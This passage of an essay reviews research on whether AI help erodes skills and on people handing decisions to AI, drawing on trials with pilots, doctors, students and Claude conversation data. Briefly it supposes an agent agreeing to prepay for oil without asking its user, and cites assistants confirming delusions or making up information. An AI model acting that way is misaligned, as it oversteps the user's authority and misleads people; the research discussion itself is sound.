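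Programming is a useful test because many people now use AI for it every day. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied professional software engineers learning an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), those with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish the work significantly faster. Because the library was new to the engineers, the result is about learning a skill, not losing one they already had.

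Shen and Tamkin also reviewed screen recordings of the sessions. Engineers who stayed engaged with the problem tended to do better on the quiz than those who handed the work over. As in the fractions experiments, people chose how to use the assistant, and keener engineers may have chosen the more demanding way.

Other trials in programming found no such loss. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of experiments from 2023 to 2026, includes one with two different assistants, ChatGPT and a program called Iris. Students with either assistant got higher scores on a programming exercise. On a supervised test without help, their gains were almost the same as the control group's, lower by 0.07 standard deviations with Iris and 0.01 with ChatGPT. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much individual scores vary; a difference of 0.07 is tiny.)

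*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), by a team that includes Maier, combined 23 studies of programming. AI help raised programmers' productivity by about a third of a standard deviation. The average effect on learning, measured by exams, was a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47, so it rules out neither a modest benefit nor a modest loss. The result counts against any claim that AI help regularly does severe damage to learning in programming, and it suggests Shen and Tamkin's result is worse than average.

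### Charging for help

People who favour cash can argue that the trader would do more of the pricing herself if every answer cost her something. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea with 124 people in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. Participants used five logical clues to put six objects in the right order. They worked alone for eight minutes, then for twenty minutes during which two of the three groups could get help, then alone for another eight.

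The help came from a simulated assistant that was always right. Each request revealed the correct position of one object, chosen at random. Each solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents in the middle phase, and each request cost either 0.1 points (1.5 cents) or 0.18 points (2.7 cents).

| | No help available | Help at 2.7 cents | Help at 1.5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests | – | 3.3 | 6.7 |
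| Improvement, in correct positions per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in the final phase | 92 | 87 | 112 |

The results fit the argument, since people offered cheaper help asked for more of it and improved less. But the sample was small, and Wu and colleagues used lenient statistical tests that looked for a difference in only one direction and accepted a 10% risk of a false positive. Neither the difference in requests nor the one in improvement would pass the usual test. The evidence for slower times in the last phase is stronger.

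Accuracy in the last phase was about the same in all three groups. Participants earned 18 cents a point at that stage, so they had a reason to keep trying, unlike those in Liu and colleagues' experiments. People who had had cheap help seem to have put in the effort needed to reach similar accuracy, but they took longer, which looks more like weaker skill than weaker persistence.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much of their twenty minutes people spent reasoning before they first asked for help. Those who spent longer improved more. Between two otherwise average people, one extra minute of solo reasoning went with about 1.5% higher predicted accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. The number of requests did not predict improvement once the researchers had allowed for initial ability. A trader who works on a price for five minutes and then asks three questions may be better off than one who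 asks a single question straight away. However, people chose how long to think, so those who thought longer may have improved more because they were more determined.

In one version of their fractions experiment, Maier and colleagues awarded ten points for a correct answer if people had used no help or only guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value. People used the assistant on about a quarter fewer problems, but when they used it they still mostly asked for answers. Their test scores did not improve. At 58%, they were the lowest of any group, although the difference was not significant.

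Charging for help therefore seems to reduce how much people use without leading them to choose the kind that teaches. It may even discourage them from asking for hints they could have learned from. Wu and colleagues charged real money, which might work better than imaginary points, but their evidence that it protected skill is weak.

### Helping people ask for less

Maier and colleagues had more success with feedback. After each practice problem, some participants saw a short message about how they had just used the assistant, what this meant for their practice, and something to notice about their understanding on later problems. The messages did not tell participants how much help to ask for, and they could still request the full answer.

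The feedback roughly halved the odds that people would ask for the full answer to a problem, and raised their odds of solving a test problem by about half. About as many people asked for at least one answer with feedback as without it, but fewer kept asking. After asking for one full answer, people without feedback asked for the next one too 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback.

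Both effects were only just statistically significant, and Maier and colleagues had tested for them in one direction only. The change in behaviour was also small. People who got the feedback without the reward asked for full answers to 13% of the nine problems, compared with 18% for people with the plain assistant, a difference of less than half a problem each. That probably doesn't explain the whole rise in test scores, so some of it may have come from the advice to watch their own understanding, or from chance. People who got feedback scored about the same as those who had never had an assistant, 67% against 65%, so the feedback may have prevented a loss, but it didn't make using the assistant much better than working without one.

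The guarded tutor in the high-school experiment had much the same effect because it didn't give students solutions. But people who want an answer can get it from another program. Maier and colleagues also cite evidence that weaker students get discouraged when a tutor withholds answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all now have learning modes that favour guiding questions, but users have to choose them, and a trader with a customer waiting has no reason to do so.

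Kewenig and colleagues studied 297 office workers who were using AI to write briefs. Before the assistant produced a draft, half of them had to use controls to state what the brief was for and how to break the job into parts. They wrote better briefs than the other half, both with the controls and on the next brief without them. There was some evidence that they also remembered the topics better three days later. Everyone still had the assistant for the second brief, so the study did not test unaided work. But the results suggest that people can still be made to think when they hand the writing over to AI.

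With this feature, people did better work but rated the assistant as less helpful and more tiring. A company that judges its assistant by how much users like it could easily drop such a feature. Bastani has suggested milder limits, such as a thirty-second wait before a hint appears or a fixed number of requests per session. Liu and colleagues doubt that measures aimed at users can help more than slightly while an assistant is always available to give the whole answer.

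### How long the losses last

Most of these tests came straight after practice. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would still be there hours or days later. If the cause was irritation or a changed sense of how long a problem should take, the effect might wear off within a few hours.

The longest delay between study and test in a trial of an ordinary chatbot is 45 days, in André Barcaui's *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch* (2025). The 120 participants studied topics in artificial intelligence either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, then took a surprise test. Those who had used ChatGPT scored 11 percentage points lower, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. The difference between the two groups of chess players also remained some weeks after training ended.

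| Trial | Help during practice | Compared with | Unaided result | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | Full answers on demand | No AI | 71% v. 77% solved | At once |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Full answers on demand | No AI | 76% v. 89% right | At once |
| Maier and colleagues | Guidance, with full answers if requested | No AI | 62% v. 65% solved, not significant | At once |
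| School mathematics | Unrestricted chatbot | No AI | Lower exam scores | Later exam |
| School mathematics | Guarded tutor | No AI | No difference | Later exam |
| Chess | Automatic tips, plus more on request | Automatic tips only | Gains of 30% v. 64% | After three months; gap persisted for weeks |
| Barcaui | Unrestricted chatbot | Traditional study | 11 points lower | 45 days |

Access to an assistant does not reliably lower later performance. The losses are clearest where people could easily get complete answers, and small or absent where the assistant gave guidance first. The school and chess trials are the best evidence that the answers themselves cause the losses, because researchers decided who could get them. In the fractions experiments, the people who did worst had chosen to get complete answers, so the cause is less clear.

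Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, had undergraduates attempt problems with AI help before a lesson, then randomly assigned them to different kinds of AI-supported practice and followed them for seven weeks. How much the students retained also depended on how that practice was organised, for example whether the program set spaced recall exercises or let them study as they pleased.

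*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines ordinary use through the records of an online mathematics platform. It reports that since generative AI became available, students have taken less time to finish the kinds of problem AI can easily solve, but only when unsupervised. On supervised tests, they remember less of that material. The records don't show who used AI, so other changes over the same years could be partly responsible. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if many unsupervised students ask AI for the answer.

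All the losses that lasted for weeks were in subjects people had just begun to study or skills they were still training in. The trader is still learning business planning, but she has ten years of practice at pricing, and an experiment lasting an afternoon or even three months can't show how quickly that skill would fade.

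## Do skilled people lose skills when machines do the work for years?

Pilots and plant operators handed much of their work to machines long before AI assistants existed. Like the trader with her pricing, they had already mastered the job. Researchers can't easily assign working pilots to ten years with or without an autopilot, so most of the evidence on them comes from observation rather than randomised trials.

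### Why automation leaves people the hard cases

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation changes the work of people who run industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong. The operator therefore has to handle the most difficult situations without the practice that routine work used to provide.

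An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new level of output with a few adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting and overcorrecting. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time only watching may control the plant like a beginner. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the expert takes over, so the job then requires more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades too, because people find it easier to recall what they use often. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Watching the plant can't replace running it. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half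 an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Suppose the assistant has set the trader's prices for three years. Then a strike at the port doubles the cost of oil on a day when the phone network is down. She has to decide what to charge and whether to hold some stock back, though she hasn't set a price herself in that time. The model of fading skill includes her lost practice, but it treats every period alike. Bainbridge adds that people may need a skill most when the machine can't help.

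*Ironies of Automation* is mainly an argument and gives no figures for how fast skills decay. Bainbridge thought the first automated plants ran well partly because their operators had learned the job by hand, which later operators would not have done. If so, a company could automate a job, see no problem for twenty years, and discover the loss of skill only when the last of the original operators retired.

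### Airline pilots

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one point on the route to the next.

The experimenters switched off different systems for different tasks and counted errors that would matter in a real flight, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. For the hand-flying tasks in the table, pilots had neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. For the navigation tasks they had no flight management computer, and for the last task the automatic failure warnings were off.

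| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Hand-flying: keep to the assigned course on arrival | 1 of 48 |
| Hand-flying: keep to the assigned altitude on arrival | 5 of 48 |
| Hand-flying: keep to the assigned speed on arrival | 7 of 48 |
| Navigation: tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Navigation: set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Navigation: find the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
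| Navigation: fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |
| Failures: check a faulty altimeter against the others | 5 of 16 |

The pilots could still fly fairly well by hand, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all these aids off. During arrival, they did not do significantly worse by hand than with the autopilot, but a study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate difference. They had more trouble after abandoning a landing, when a lot happens quickly. In one of the two hand-flown versions of that task, they missed the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions.

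The pilots did worse on the thinking tasks. Only one completed the navigation exercise without a serious error. Nearly all remembered how to work the radio equipment, but many failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this mentally was "flat-out intellectual work".

Pilots almost always noticed when an instrument went wrong, but often didn't resolve the problem. When the experimenters made every airspeed reading false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the readings until they set off the warning that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings stop providing enough lift. Half set it off at least four times.

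About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked pilots what they were thinking about. With the flight management computer on, pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they had to navigate for themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep their skills by following what the computer does. That may be right, but the correlation could also arise because pilots who find it hard to concentrate both daydream more and make more mistakes, whatever the computer has done to their skills.

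The study tested each pilot once, so it can't show how well they navigated before they had the computer. Some of the tasks may also be hard for anyone, since most of the pilots had never flown to the airport in the simulation and the copilot had instructions not to point out mistakes. But an earlier experiment that measured pilots' skills before a break from flying found a similar contrast between manual and thinking skills. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues reported training pilots to proficiency, stopping all their flying for four months and then testing them again. The pilots' control of the aircraft had lasted well, but their ability to recall procedures, keep track of steps and do mental calculations had declined significantly. Together the two studies are fairly good evidence that thinking skills fade faster than manual skills without practice, but weaker evidence about how much of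 the decline automation causes.

### Doctors who look for growths in the bowel

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues asked whether doctors who get used to these marks become worse at finding adenomas without them.

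Four centres in Poland introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

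Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The comparison can't show that AI caused the fall, though the result has become a standard example of AI deskilling. All four centres adopted the system within three weeks of one another, so there was no centre without AI to compare them with. Detection also depends heavily on patients' age. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. At those rates, a drop in the share of older patients from 50% to 40% would lower the overall rate from 25.2% to 23.1%, even if every doctor worked exactly as before.

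The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The new patients may have differed in ways the records missed, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Doctors with more patients to see may also have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent searching. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season could have made a difference.

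Two other figures in the study are reasons for caution. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI on, also lower than the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. Either the AI added too little to make up for a real decline in the doctors' skill, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind more likely to become cancer, was practically the same before and after.

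Lack of practice would also be a surprising cause of such a fast fall, because the doctors had decades of experience and still did nearly half of their later examinations without AI. Their unaided practice had dropped by less than a fifth. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the AI was off. That kind of dependency would reflect less effort rather than less skill, and it might be easier to reverse.

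Later studies have not confirmed the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres, rather than those in which the doctor found an adenoma.

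| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In more than 1,500 examinations after AI was withdrawn, neither experienced nor inexperienced doctors did significantly worse than before they had it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall of about five points. AI also hadn't helped them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could hide a loss of skill, and some did very few examinations in the last phase. The study also didn't count small growths, which may be the ones an inattentive doctor misses.

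*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at one centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also links the Polish decline to less experienced doctors, but the Polish study had none. Because the doctors at this centre kept working in both kinds of room, the study can't show what would happen to someone who used AI every day.

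On balance, the Polish result is a reason to run better trials rather than proof that AI deskills doctors. Budzyń and two colleagues took much the same view in their reply to letters about the study, which they described as designed to generate hypotheses.

### Drivers with satellite navigation

Satellite navigation takes over more of the task than a polyp detector does. A doctor using a detector still has to steer the camera and search the bowel, but a driver can follow one instruction after another without knowing where she is.

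Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers on simulated routes for *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020). Those who had used GPS more over their lives were worse at finding their way without it. When the researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more steeply in the memory people use to build a mental map. The heavier users had not reported a poorer sense of direction at the start, which counts against the idea that they used GPS more because they were already bad navigators.

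Following the same people for three years is an advantage, but 13 drivers is a very small sample. In a group that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.55 to pass the usual test for statistical significance, and one or two unusual drivers can produce that. Nobody assigned the drivers to use GPS, either. Someone who retired or moved to a new city might have started using it more and also changed in other ways.

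### Calculators in schools

Handing a task to a machine does not always weaken the skill. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart, 1986) combined 79 studies of calculator use. In every grade but the fourth, pupils of average ability who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching became better at working with paper and pencil than pupils who did not use them. In the fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten, sustained calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills.

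Aimee Ellington's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels in Precollege Mathematics Classes* (2003) reached a similar conclusion from 54 studies. Pupils' skills improved when calculators were part of both teaching and testing. When pupils took the test without one, the results were mixed, but calculators did not hinder the development of their skills.

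These findings count strongly against the idea that a powerful tool must do harm. But the pupils were still doing arithmetic, because their teachers explained the methods, set exercises on paper, and used the calculator for only part of the work. A teacher who replaced every written sum with a calculator might get a different result. The fourth-grade exception may be a sign of this, since many children that age are still learning to multiply and divide, but the meta-analysis can't confirm it.

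The calculator studies are also about failing to learn a skill, not losing one, so they can't show what happens to an accountant who learned long division at school and hasn't done any for thirty years.

### What makes a loss more likely

The worst results come from tasks that the machine took over almost completely. The flight management computer had done all the routine navigating, and none of the 16 pilots had recently practised navigating by radio beacons alone. But 11 of them flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, and they could still control the aircraft. Pupils with calculators kept doing written sums. The doctors in Poland and Norway still had to search for themselves, and the evidence that they lost any skill is inconsistent.

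How often people practise is hard to separate from how much the machine does, because a machine that does everything leaves nothing to practise. Still, a pilot could in principle let the computer fly nearly every route and navigate one flight a month by hand. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators control the process themselves for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was too risky. But practice has to resemble the emergency. When Casner and colleagues gave pilots false instrument readings, those who said they had practised recognising puzzling readings did no better than the others. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

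Skill loss also depends on the kind of skill, and well-learned movements last longest. The evidence on fixed procedures is mixed, since the pilots in the simulator could still tune a beacon but those in the 1971 experiment forgot steps after four months. Judgement about an unfamiliar situation seems especially vulnerable, because people have to combine many facts that are true only at that moment.

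No study has varied these features one at a time, so their effects are reasonable guesses. If the guesses are right, the trader would probably keep her mental arithmetic, because she still counts out change all day. Her sense of what customers will pay for oil in a bad month is at greater risk if the assistant sets every price and she approves each one without looking. Setting the prices herself one day a week might be enough to keep it.

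AI assistants mostly take over this kind of thinking, so the results for pilots' navigation may be more relevant than those for their hand-flying. But no study of generative AI covers a period comparable to three years of GPS use or a career in automated cockpits. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes the long-run effects of repeated offloading to AI as unresolved. It gives equations for how a decline or an improvement might unfold, but doesn't measure either.

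### When a skill is obsolete

Many people can no longer use a slide rule or start a fire without matches, and few of them are worse off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. A doctor who no longer scans every frame for growths might spend more time making sure the camera has seen the whole bowel. They call this skill reallocation and don't consider it harmful in itself.

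It is a good argument when the tool rarely fails and a failure does little harm. Suppose the trader's assistant is unavailable three days a year, and she loses a day's profit of $10 each time because she can no longer set prices. That costs her $30 a year. If keeping up the skill takes an hour a week in which she could have earned a dollar at the stall, practice costs her $52 a year. She would be sensible to let the skill go. The calculation changes if the provider might close the service for good, as Danaher's test of likely disconnection implies. It changes even more for a pilot, because a single failure in a whole career could kill everyone on board.

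The argument also fails if people call a skill obsolete when only part of it is. Pilots may well stop needing to tune radio beacons. The pilots in the simulator could still do that, but many struggled to keep track of where the aircraft was, which they need to do whatever equipment they have. Similarly, the trader can forget how to add long columns of figures as long as she has a calculator, but if she types 30 instead of 0.30 for transport, she has to notice that a litre of oil can't cost $31.80. People need to be able to recognize an implausible answer as long as they are responsible for checking the machine.

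A loss of skill that does no harm to one generation may harm the next. The trader learned to price before she had an assistant, so she may still notice bad prices for years after she stops setting them. A daughter who takes over the stall having only ever approved prices on a phone would, like Bainbridge's later operators, have no experience of her own to judge by.

Van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation becomes unsafe when hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is missing or misleading. They recommend regular work or simulation with the AI off, and separate checks on how well doctors perform with and without it. But doctors who practise on real patients with the AI off may miss more adenomas. In the later months of the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. The gap could be due to chance, but if it is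 real, about three in every hundred patients examined this way will go home with an adenoma that the AI would have helped the doctor find.

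## Does AI help take over choices as well as tasks?

People can lose a skill and still make their own choices. A driver who can't find her way without satellite navigation still decides where to go. People may also give up choices while keeping the skill, as when a driver with an excellent sense of direction asks an app where to spend the weekend and goes wherever it suggests. The evidence on pilots and doctors therefore can't show whether people who use AI still set their own goals.

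### When a task contains a decision

Suppose oil costs the trader $2.10 a litre, including transport. At $2.30 she would sell 100 litres a week and make $20. At $2.60 she would sell only 50 litres but make $25, and some of her regular customers would start buying their oil, and perhaps their rice, elsewhere.

If she asks the assistant which price would earn the most this week, she has already decided what she wants and is asking it only to do the calculation. If she just asks what to charge and it answers $2.60, the answer also settles whether this week's profit matters more than keeping her regulars, and she may not notice that there was a decision to make.

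She could hand over every sum and still make that decision, as long as she states her aim first. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. It makes an exception for skills people need to see their situation accurately, or to judge and act by their own values. The trader can probably do without long addition, but if she no longer knows which customers a higher price would drive away, she can't weigh that loss against the profit.

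### How often people hand decisions to Claude

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

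In one example, a woman wants to save a forest from developers but is short of time, so she asks an AI to draft her comment to the authorities. If the comment doesn't express her position, she has acted against her values, even though she knows what she thinks and could have written the comment herself.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a person's values are seldom clear from a transcript. They rated each kind of disempowerment potential as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

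| Potential for | What happens in the conversation | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI could give the user a false picture of reality | It confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Distorted value judgements | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | The user does this systematically |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values | The user hands over many of them, in different areas of life |

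Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The most common was severe potential for distorted beliefs, at 0.076%, or about one in 1,300. Moderate cases were more common, especially in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development.

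When people handed over actions, Claude most often wrote a complete script. For example, users asked what to say to a romantic partner and seemed to send the answer word for word. About one conversation in 5,500 contained signs that someone had acted against their own values, such as regret at sending a message Claude had drafted. The true rate is probably higher, because people may regret a message without going back to tell Claude.

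Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Positive ratings were more common than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds, and in those where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when users showed signs of having judged or acted against their own values, often by expressing regret. The ratings can't show that people prefer an AI to decide for them, because nobody saw how the same user would have rated a different answer.

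All these figures depend on other versions of Claude. One model filtered out conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a stronger one classified the rest. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because the model could rate a conversation severe when the human rated it moderate and still be within one level.

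Errors also matter more when the thing being counted is rare. If the model wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would add 0.05 percentage points, most of the 0.076% for distorted beliefs. The model did make mistakes, such as flagging users who had told Claude to call *them* master when it was looking for users who treated Claude as their master. The filter also discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The rates are therefore rough estimates, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

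They also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't distinguish someone who asked for a decision once from someone who asked every day. They had no comparison group without AI, and a person who asks Claude whether to leave her husband might otherwise have asked her sister. The study is good evidence that some people hand personal decisions to an AI, but it can't show that they make fewer decisions for themselves than they used to.

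### Accepting answers without checking them

People can also lose control of a decision by accepting whatever the AI tells them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a ChatGPT assistant if they wished. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation.

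In the first experiment, 238 people had the assistant and 121 did not. In the third, all 450 participants solved one randomly placed puzzle without the assistant for comparison. About half earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

| Puzzles solved correctly | No AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
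| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

In the first experiment, people consulted the assistant on about half the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they gave that answer 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer without evaluating it. They contrast it with offloading, in which people use the tool but keep reasoning for themselves.

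The 80% figure exaggerates how much people surrendered, because many would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. People without AI got more than half the puzzles wrong. A better measure is the effect of a wrong AI on the share of correct answers, which fell by 14 percentage points. People consulted the AI on only 53% of those puzzles, so if it made no difference on the others, the drop was about 27 points on the puzzles where they consulted it, which is still large. But some people may have read the explanation, thought about it and found it convincing, so a copied answer doesn't prove that nobody checked.

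People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

People who got a reward and feedback rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for those who got neither. But even they did much worse with a wrong AI than with no AI. Shaw and Nave tested the two measures only together, so the money may have done little by itself. The feedback also showed people that the assistant made mistakes, whereas the trader won't learn that a price was too low unless she checks her takings.

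Every puzzle had one correct answer, and the researchers had set the goal of finding it. Participants handed over a task, and often the checking too, but not the choice of goal. People might think harder about a decision that affects their marriage or their business. They might also find it harder to spot bad advice, since they can't check a recommendation to open a second stall the way they can check a sum.

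Neither study was about agents that buy, book or negotiate for people. Users of such agents may see only the result. Suppose the trader's agent gets oil for $1.70 a litre instead of $1.80 by agreeing to pay in advance. It has decided for her that the saving is worth the risk that the oil never arrives. If an assistant had only drafted the message, she could have read the terms before sending it. She could still have that chance with an agent by telling it to ask before agreeing to pay in advance, but only if she thought of the problem beforehand.

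### What cash recipients planned and what they did

OpenResearch, which ran the American trial of $1,000 a month, defines agency as people's ability and resources to think about, plan and pursue goals that fit their values. Its *Key Findings* (2024) on agency reports that the money increased it. One recipient, Kendra, said, "I feel more in control of my destiny." Recipients were 5% more likely than the control group to say they had a budget and 8% more likely to say they planned for large expenses.

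These are mostly survey answers, and people who receive $1,000 a month may want to sound responsible. Some of the changes were also tiny. Recipients' desire to plan for the future rose by 1.5% of the control group's average. Figures from the same page and from OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on employment let us compare what recipients said they wanted with what they did.

| What recipients said | What they did |
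|---|---|
| 6 points more likely to plan further education | 3.3 points more likely to study or train in the final year |
| 5 points more likely to have a business idea by the third year | No significant difference in starting a business |
| 5.5 points more likely, if looking for a job, to insist on interesting or meaningful work | No improvement in job quality |
| More likely to budget and to plan large purchases | About 20 more minutes a month on their finances |

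Recipients' actions changed less than their plans, and some of the differences in the table are uncertain. After OpenResearch adjusted for the number of comparisons, the result for job preferences and most of the results for education were no longer statistically significant. The average for businesses may hide differences between groups. By the third year, Black recipients were 9 percentage points more likely to have started or helped to start a business, and women were 5 points more likely. But researchers who compare many groups will find some differences by chance.

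The gap between plans and actions doesn't show that someone else was choosing for recipients. A person who thinks about starting a business and decides against it has still made a choice. Others may have wanted to carry out their plans but been unable to. One recipient, Sophia, finished a degree and got two good job offers, but turned both down because she had no working car and the buses didn't reach either workplace.

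Their reasons for working less also varied. Nathan halved his 50-hour week to spend time with his four-year-old son. Shawn, who had been working 72 hours a week, took a break and mostly played a video game. Lisa took a lower-paid job with better prospects and was earning nearly six figures two years later. A funder might have approved of Lisa's choice more than Shawn's, but the same payment left both free to choose. OpenResearch selected these stories, so we can't tell from them how common such choices were.

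### Money that steers and AI that only lists options

Donors who give cash can still make choices for the people who receive it, by setting conditions or limiting what they buy, as the Cash and Counseling programmes did. Donors can also influence choices without setting rules. Suppose the charity calls the trader's $1,000 a business grant and sends a leaflet that recommends buying a freezer. Nobody will check what she buys, but she may buy the freezer because she assumes the charity knows best, or because she hopes for a second grant. The timing of payments can also influence people, as in Kenya, where two years of monthly payments did less for business than a lump sum.

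After reading the charity's leaflet, the trader still has to go to the shop and pay for the freezer, which gives her several chances to change her mind. An AI agent with access to her account could recommend the freezer and order it in the same minute.

An AI can also leave the choice to the user. The trader could ask for a list of suppliers with their prices and terms, and tell the assistant not to recommend one. She could even have it ask her what she wants from the stall. Sharma and colleagues classed an assistant as having no potential to distort users' values if it helped them clarify those values and offered several perspectives without imposing a judgement.

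But a list of options also shapes the choice. If the area has eight wholesalers and the assistant lists three, it has already ruled out five. Reminding the trader that the decision is hers may not change much either. In a separate test by Sharma and colleagues, the AI grader sometimes rated identical advice differently only because one version included a phrase like "but you know best". The trader might follow both versions equally closely.

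Many people also want to be told what to do, not just given a list. Sharma and colleagues found that such requests were very common in conversations where users handed over actions. They also tested a preference model, a program that companies use in training to predict which answers people will like. On 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over, choosing the answers that the program rated highest didn't much change how often the assistant did so. A company that wants its assistant to leave choices to users will probably have to train it specifically to do so.

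### How to tell whose goals they are

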